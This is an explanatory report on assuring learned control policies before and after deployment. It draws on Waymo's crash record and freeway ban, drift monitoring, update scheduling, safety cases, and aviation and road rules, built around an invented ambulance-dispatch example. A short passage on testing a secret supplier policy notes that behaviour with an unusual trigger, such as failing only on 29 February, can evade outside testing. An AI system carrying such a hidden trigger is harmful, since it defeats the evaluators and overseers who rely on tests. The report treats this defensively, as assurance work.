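*Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that many experts were sceptical of the rollout. A member of Congress who shared these doubts said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of them, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). Published counts of rejected and harmful recommendations would let outsiders judge for themselves.

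Factory schedulers raise a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues found several forms of learned scheduler in operating use, but they point out that this doesn't show that schedules are issued without human approval. If planners can change every schedule, years of successful use are evidence about the planners and the scheduler together. They also found no common basis for judging long-run performance in the field.

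### Waymo's average and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis have reached the stage of wider control. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. In those figures, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

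Independent evidence supports the overall figure. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by US car insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes, it found 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

On 11 November 2026, California barred these cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The events before the ban show that this was a known weakness:

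- In November 2025, Waymo began to offer freeway trips in California.
- In May 2026, it paused them after cars had entered construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).
- The recall report described more than a dozen such incursions, as Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, recounts.
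- From late July, Waymo gradually brought freeway rides back.
- On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on one freeway. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

The average and the ban are compatible, partly because a rare condition hardly affects an average. Through March 2026, Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway closure, and that the cars are 100 times as dangerous there as a human driver is on an ordinary road. Those miles would add only about 0.04 crashes per million miles, and the reduction in crashes relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

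The outcome measure also leaves out near misses. The company says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't appear in a count of injury crashes, even though a car that drives into a work zone could kill someone on foot.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers covers surface streets and excludes freeways, so the 82% doesn't show how its cars compare with people on freeways, even if Waymo's total includes freeway miles. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older versions drove many of the miles.

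Three cars entered the same closure on the same day, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so one fault can cause many failures across a fleet before anyone responds.

Waymo responded by moving freeway driving back to an earlier stage. It stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California, and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On city streets, where the evidence is strongest, its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requires evidence from the conditions in which the cars failed, which another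 100 million good miles on city streets would not provide.

The summer fix needed the same kind of evidence. If cars had been entering one in every 100 closures they encountered, Waymo would have needed 299 closures without an incursion to show, at 95% confidence, that the new software lowered that rate. Some of these could be staged on a test track, as long as they resemble real closures.

### Monitoring for changed conditions

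The team has to watch for early signs that a live policy has become less safe, because waiting for failures takes too long. If the ambulance policy's failure rate rose from one shift in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the first failure would still take an average of 16 months to appear.

It should track how common each condition is, as well as whether the declared limits hold. In the earlier example, the service exceeded its failure limit when stretched shifts rose from 2% to 5% of all shifts, although every shift stayed within the operating conditions. This change is hard to detect in one month of about 60 shifts, because the expected number of stretched shifts rises only from 1.2 to 3. Over six months, the expected numbers are about 7 and 18, which are much easier to tell apart.

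The team can spot problems sooner by tracking how close the system comes to its limits than by waiting for failures. If districts used to go uncovered for 5 minutes in a typical shift and now go uncovered for 15, something has changed, even though the limit is 30. A rise in human overrides can also signal a problem. At a rate of 7%, dispatchers would override about 118 of the 1,680 decisions in a week, and if overrides were independent, random variation would rarely take the count above 150. Real overrides come in clusters, which makes the count vary more, so the team should set the alarm level from its own records.

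Monitors can also track the policy's behaviour directly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops robot monitors that need no examples of failure. One compares the overlapping plans that a policy produces at successive moments, since large differences between them suggest erratic behaviour. Another uses a model that interprets images and text to assess whether the robot is making progress. The two complement each other, because a policy can consistently follow a plan that isn't working. For the dispatcher, a similar sign of erratic behaviour would be a policy that picks ambulance 4 and then, a few seconds later with nothing changed, picks ambulance 7.

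An alarm needs a planned response, such as returning to the advice stage until someone finds the cause. Otherwise staff will learn to ignore the alarm.

### Retesting after each update

An update can invalidate earlier evidence about how a policy behaves. The team should treat any change to the release path as an update, including a new road map or a new version of the dispatch software, because either can change what the policy does.

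Most of the work of retesting a new version takes little effort. The team can rerun the known incidents and every shift on which an earlier version failed, then compare the old and new versions on the same simulated shifts. If the new version fixes five failing shifts but breaks three others, someone should examine those three even though the total number of failures has fallen. The full simulated test against the failure limit takes under an hour, so the team has little reason to skip it. The new version should then run in shadow while the old one stays in control. After the switch, the old version should remain ready to take over again.

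Updating less often also reduces the risk. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) studies how to plan a series of updates before training the new versions. The paper gives the example of AI-based medical devices, where US guidance lets makers specify in advance how they will develop and evaluate future changes.

They call an update unsafe if the new policy has a lower average value than the one it replaces. In their theoretical model, a policy improves by an average of μ per period, with random variation of size σ. If the team waits h periods between updates, the chance that an update is unsafe is

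Φ(−μ√h / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average improvement grows in proportion to h and the random variation only in proportion to √h, so a longer wait makes a real improvement easier to tell from luck. Suppose the ambulance service retrains every month and μ is half of σ. Over four years, the formula gives:

| Time between updates | Updates | Chance that each is unsafe | Expected unsafe updates |
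|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 48 | 31% | 14.8 |
| 4 months | 12 | 16% | 1.9 |
| 16 months | 3 | 2.3% | 0.07 |

Waiting leaves an outdated policy in place. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the schedule with the highest average value that keeps the expected number of unsafe updates within a budget ε. They estimate the value of each version and the risk of each possible switch from past training runs, then use a program to find the best path through the possible update times. Updates can be closer together when learning is fast and steady, and further apart when it is slow or noisy. In the model, making the budget ten times stricter adds a roughly fixed amount to each wait rather than making it ten times longer.

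In simulations with the clearest improvements and a budget of 0.01, this method kept 82% of the gain from updating every time, compared with 53% for updates at fixed intervals. It also did at least as well as every alternative on data from a large stroke trial. The stroke tests used 500 training sequences resampled from that one trial, so they can't show how well a schedule would work for other patients. Zhou and colleagues also note that the budget applies to estimated risks, so a schedule can meet it even when the actual risk exceeds it.

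The method also assumes that the population stays the same and that the policy in use doesn't affect the data used to train later policies. Neither assumption holds for the ambulance service, because demand changes and each year's records depend on the dispatch policy in use at the time.

Zhou and colleagues state in their conclusion that the budget controls how often updates do harm, but not how much harm they do. This is the most serious limitation for safety-critical use. An update that slows the average response by one second and an update that leaves a district without ambulances every night each count as one unsafe update. With a budget of 0.1, the chance of any unsafe update is at most 10%, but that update could be either of these. An update that speeds up most responses but doubles the rate of failed shifts might not count as unsafe at all, because the definition is based only on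 the average.

A schedule like this can limit how many chances the team takes, but each new version still has to pass the failure tests before it controls anything.

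## Judging whether the evidence is enough to release the policy

Before the ambulance policy controls anything, someone has to decide whether its test results justify that step. A safety case is an argument, based on those results, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment, which is roughly how UL Standards & Engagement defines the term in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

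### From evidence to a claim

NCC Group (2026) illustrates the idea with a car's MOT certificate, which shows that the car passed Britain's annual vehicle test. The certificate is evidence for the claim that the car is roadworthy. An owner who relies on it six months later has to assume that nothing important has worn out since the test. A bald tyre would make the claim false even though the certificate is genuine and in date.

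Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) uses it for learned systems. Rectangles hold claims, rounded boxes hold context such as the operating conditions, and parallelograms hold explanations of how smaller claims support a larger one. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support, so readers can see which doubts remain.

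Bragg and Habli's diagram divides "acceptably safe" into four claims: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is safe. They leave the evidence for these claims to later work. The ambulance team can drop the claim about learning because it freezes each version of the policy before testing.

### SAFE-RL and missing evidence

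A team that sets out to support a claim may overlook evidence against it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds its framework, SAFE-RL, around questions. The 17 questions fall under three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. Developers have to support each answer with evidence.

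Three specialists applied SAFE-RL to their own projects. One project involved ground vehicles, although the abstract describes all three as small-drone applications. The paper prints the specialists' answers to two questions, which are summarised here.

| Question | Drone separation | Drone routes | Ground vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system detect unfamiliar or hostile situations? | Yes, by measuring how far observations lie from the training data | No complete answer; assumes existing fault detection will help | Yes, an algorithm detects an adversary |
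| Does the human overseer see the factors that matter most for safety? | Yes, a screen will show paths, distances and errors | Yes, the overseer will see paths, confidence and risks | Not applicable; only the people training the vehicles oversee them |

The route-planning specialist's answer shows an obvious gap, but some of the "yes" answers are incomplete too. For example, an algorithm that detects an adversary may not recognise unfamiliar terrain. Both descriptions of the overseer's screen are in the future tense, and a planned screen is not evidence. None of the printed answers gives a test result, such as how often a detector misses an unfamiliar situation.

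SAFE-RL can therefore reveal gaps, but this trial doesn't show whether it reveals more than an ordinary review would. All three specialists had also helped refine the framework.

### What aviation and road-vehicle rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for AI. Its non-binding Concept Paper reached Issue 02 in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August, and a September conference paper by EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 as proposed.

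The binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to each branch of aviation in 2026. EASA's September paper doesn't list that second proposal among its recent work.

EASA's central requirement is learning assurance, which means evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that one objective calls for measurable bounds on how well a model generalises. The developer has to produce and defend these bounds. EASA also requires developers to choose measurable performance indicators, according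 to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and would at first bar safety-related systems from learning during operation.

Aviation software has an assurance level, with A for software whose failure would be most dangerous. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially reject learned components at levels A and B, which could exclude a policy however low its measured failure rate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. It agreed on a way to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, at level D, a low assurance level. It expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, then show that the finished model meets them. The FAA is concerned that a planned international standard, ED-324/ARP6983, emphasizes the development process too much and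 the finished model too little. The standard was due in mid-2026, and its first edition was to cover only levels C and D.

UL 4600 requires a safety argument for road vehicles. UL (2020) lists topics that developers must cover, including risk analysis, testing and data integrity, but developers set and justify their own pass marks. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026 and applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, takes a similar approach. According to slides by Critical Systems Labs, it calls for a "project-specific assurance argument" because its drafters considered detailed general requirements impossible.

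In both fields, developers have to supply most of the numbers themselves and argue that those numbers are good enough. The ambulance team has to do the same, although neither EASA's guidance nor UL 4600 was written for ambulance dispatch.

### The ambulance service's evidence table

Suppose the team applies for limited control, in which the policy assigns non-urgent calls on weekday shifts and dispatchers handle the rest. The team has repeated its simulations with this division of work because the dispatchers' choices affect which ambulances are free. The results below are invented.

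| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible assignments: no crew gets a call it cannot take | The fixed check rejected all 10,000 impossible assignments that testers entered | The recorded status of each vehicle is correct | A busy or out-of-service ambulance gets a call |
| Failure rate: at most 1 shift in 10,000 fails | 1 failure in 63,000 simulated shifts | Simulated shifts fail as often as real ones | A common cause of failure that the simulator omits |
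| Rare disturbances: storms do not push the rate over the limit | No failed shift in 3,000 simulated storms | Real storms cause the same combinations of problems | A past storm that also cut off the radio network |
| Fallback: dispatchers can take over safely | No failed shift in 2,000 simulated crashes at peak demand | Dispatchers respond as quickly as in the simulation | A call waits over two minutes in a live drill |
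| Match with live conditions: the simulator resembles the service | In three months of shadow running, delays, refusals and handovers stayed within the simulated ranges | Conditions stay similar in other seasons and once the policy acts | Position reports arrive later than any delay tested |

After the policy failed in earlier storm tests, the team redesigned it to hand over to dispatchers whenever a road closure and an ambulance breakdown coincide. The redesigned policy had no failures in 3,000 storms, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one per 1,000 storms. Even if storms hit one shift in 100, ten times as many as the team assumed, they would add at most about 0.1 failed shifts per 10,000.

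The fixed check shows only that an ambulance is available, not that it is the best choice. Similarly, under EASA's September paper, an AI tool may not need its own approval if an independent check fully verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked.

### Adding up the risks

The total risk can be too high even when each claim passes its own test. Suppose the 63,000 simulated shifts included no computer crashes, but the service's logs record a crash in about one shift in 200. The team then has to add the failures caused by crashes to those it measured in simulation.

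To have 95% confidence in the total, the team can calculate each bound at 97.5%. The simulated shifts then give an upper bound of 0.88 failures per 10,000 shifts. The 2,000 simulated crashes give a fallback failure rate of at most 0.18%, which adds about 0.09 failures per 10,000 shifts. The total is about 0.97, just within the limit of 1.

If the team had stopped after 300 crashes without a failure, the fallback's share would have been 0.61 and the total about 1.5. The evidence would have been too weak for approval, even though no test had gone badly.

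### Why tests on one simulator are not independent

The tests of the failure rate, storms and fallback all use the same simulator. Suppose each has a 10% chance of missing a particular dangerous fault. If the misses were independent, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time.

Suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a simulator error that affects every test. The chance that all three tests miss the fault is then about 8%, or 80 times as high. A fourth test on the same simulator would hardly reduce that chance.

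For any two pieces of evidence, the assessor should ask what single mistake could spoil both. An error in the simulator, for example, would not affect timing tests of the software on the control room's computers. A second simulator helps if another team builds it, but both simulators can leave out the same events if the teams use the same records.

The comparison with live conditions deserves the most scrutiny because three other claims depend on it. If shadow running shows that position reports arrive later than the simulator assumed, the team has to repeat all three sets of simulations.

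### A case for release with limits

The assessor could reasonably approve the ambulance team's application. The claim is narrow, the combined risk is within the limit, and dispatchers still handle every life-threatening call. The remaining doubts determine the limits on the approval:

- Shadow running took place only in spring, so the approval ends in October. The policy then returns to shadow running to collect winter data.
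- Dispatchers may become less watchful, so the team inserts errors in monthly drills. The approval lapses if dispatchers catch fewer than nine in ten.
- The evidence applies to one version of the policy, so retraining ends the approval.

This evidence doesn't support letting the policy assign life-threatening calls. Dispatchers assigned those calls in every simulated shift, so the tests contain no results for how the policy would assign them.

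### A case for refusal

Imrie and colleagues give an example of refusal with their simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to meet a 60% success target, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10% of missions. After the developers' tests, a separate team ran its own checks, using a plan the developers could not see. One was model checking, which calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's possible states.

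| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Separate team's 500 ordinary missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Separate team's 250 missions starting near an obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near an obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that it had not passed verification and advised going back to the training and test plans.

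The refusal is sound because the developers have to show that the vehicle is safe, and their passing results are weak evidence that it meets the 60% target. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would reach 60% in their test about one time in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the target would take about 10,000 missions if 60.8% of them succeeded. The 57.6% result is also weak evidence that the vehicle misses the target, since a vehicle that met it exactly would do that badly in 250 missions about one time in four, but the assessor doesn't have to prove that the vehicle is unsafe.

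The close agreement between 60.2%, 60.8% and 60.4% adds little confidence. The model checker's probabilities came from another 5,000 missions in the same simulator, which Imrie and colleagues assume represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. If the real wheels slip, all three figures could be wrong.

### Testing a policy that the supplier keeps secret

GS and colleagues designed *CORE-RL* for buyers with several suppliers, such as phone companies. The assessor sends the policy an observation, receives an action and applies it in a simulator that the assessor controls. The assessor also defines success and safety, because the supplier may have trained the policy for different goals.

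For the ambulance policy, an outside assessor could work like this:

1. Get a fixed copy and run it on computers with no connection to the supplier. With remote access only, the supplier could change the policy during the test or record the test shifts and train on them.
2. Keep the test plan secret and save some unused shifts for a retest.
3. Restart the policy as well as the simulator before each shift, so that nothing the policy has stored links one shift to the next.
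4. Estimate the failure rate from randomly drawn shifts, and report searches for difficult cases separately.
5. Measure the response time over the connection that the control room will use.

GS and colleagues have not yet tried their method in a real deployment. Outside testing can also miss behaviour that needs an unusual trigger. For example, a policy that fails only on 29 February will pass every test that uses other dates.

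Outside testing also cannot meet EASA's requirements for learning assurance, which include traceable training data. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation.

A supplier could let an independent assessor inspect the training data and development records in confidence and report the conclusions to the buyer. If the supplier refuses, the ambulance service could still use the policy for advice, provided dispatchers have the time and information to check each recommendation before acting on it.
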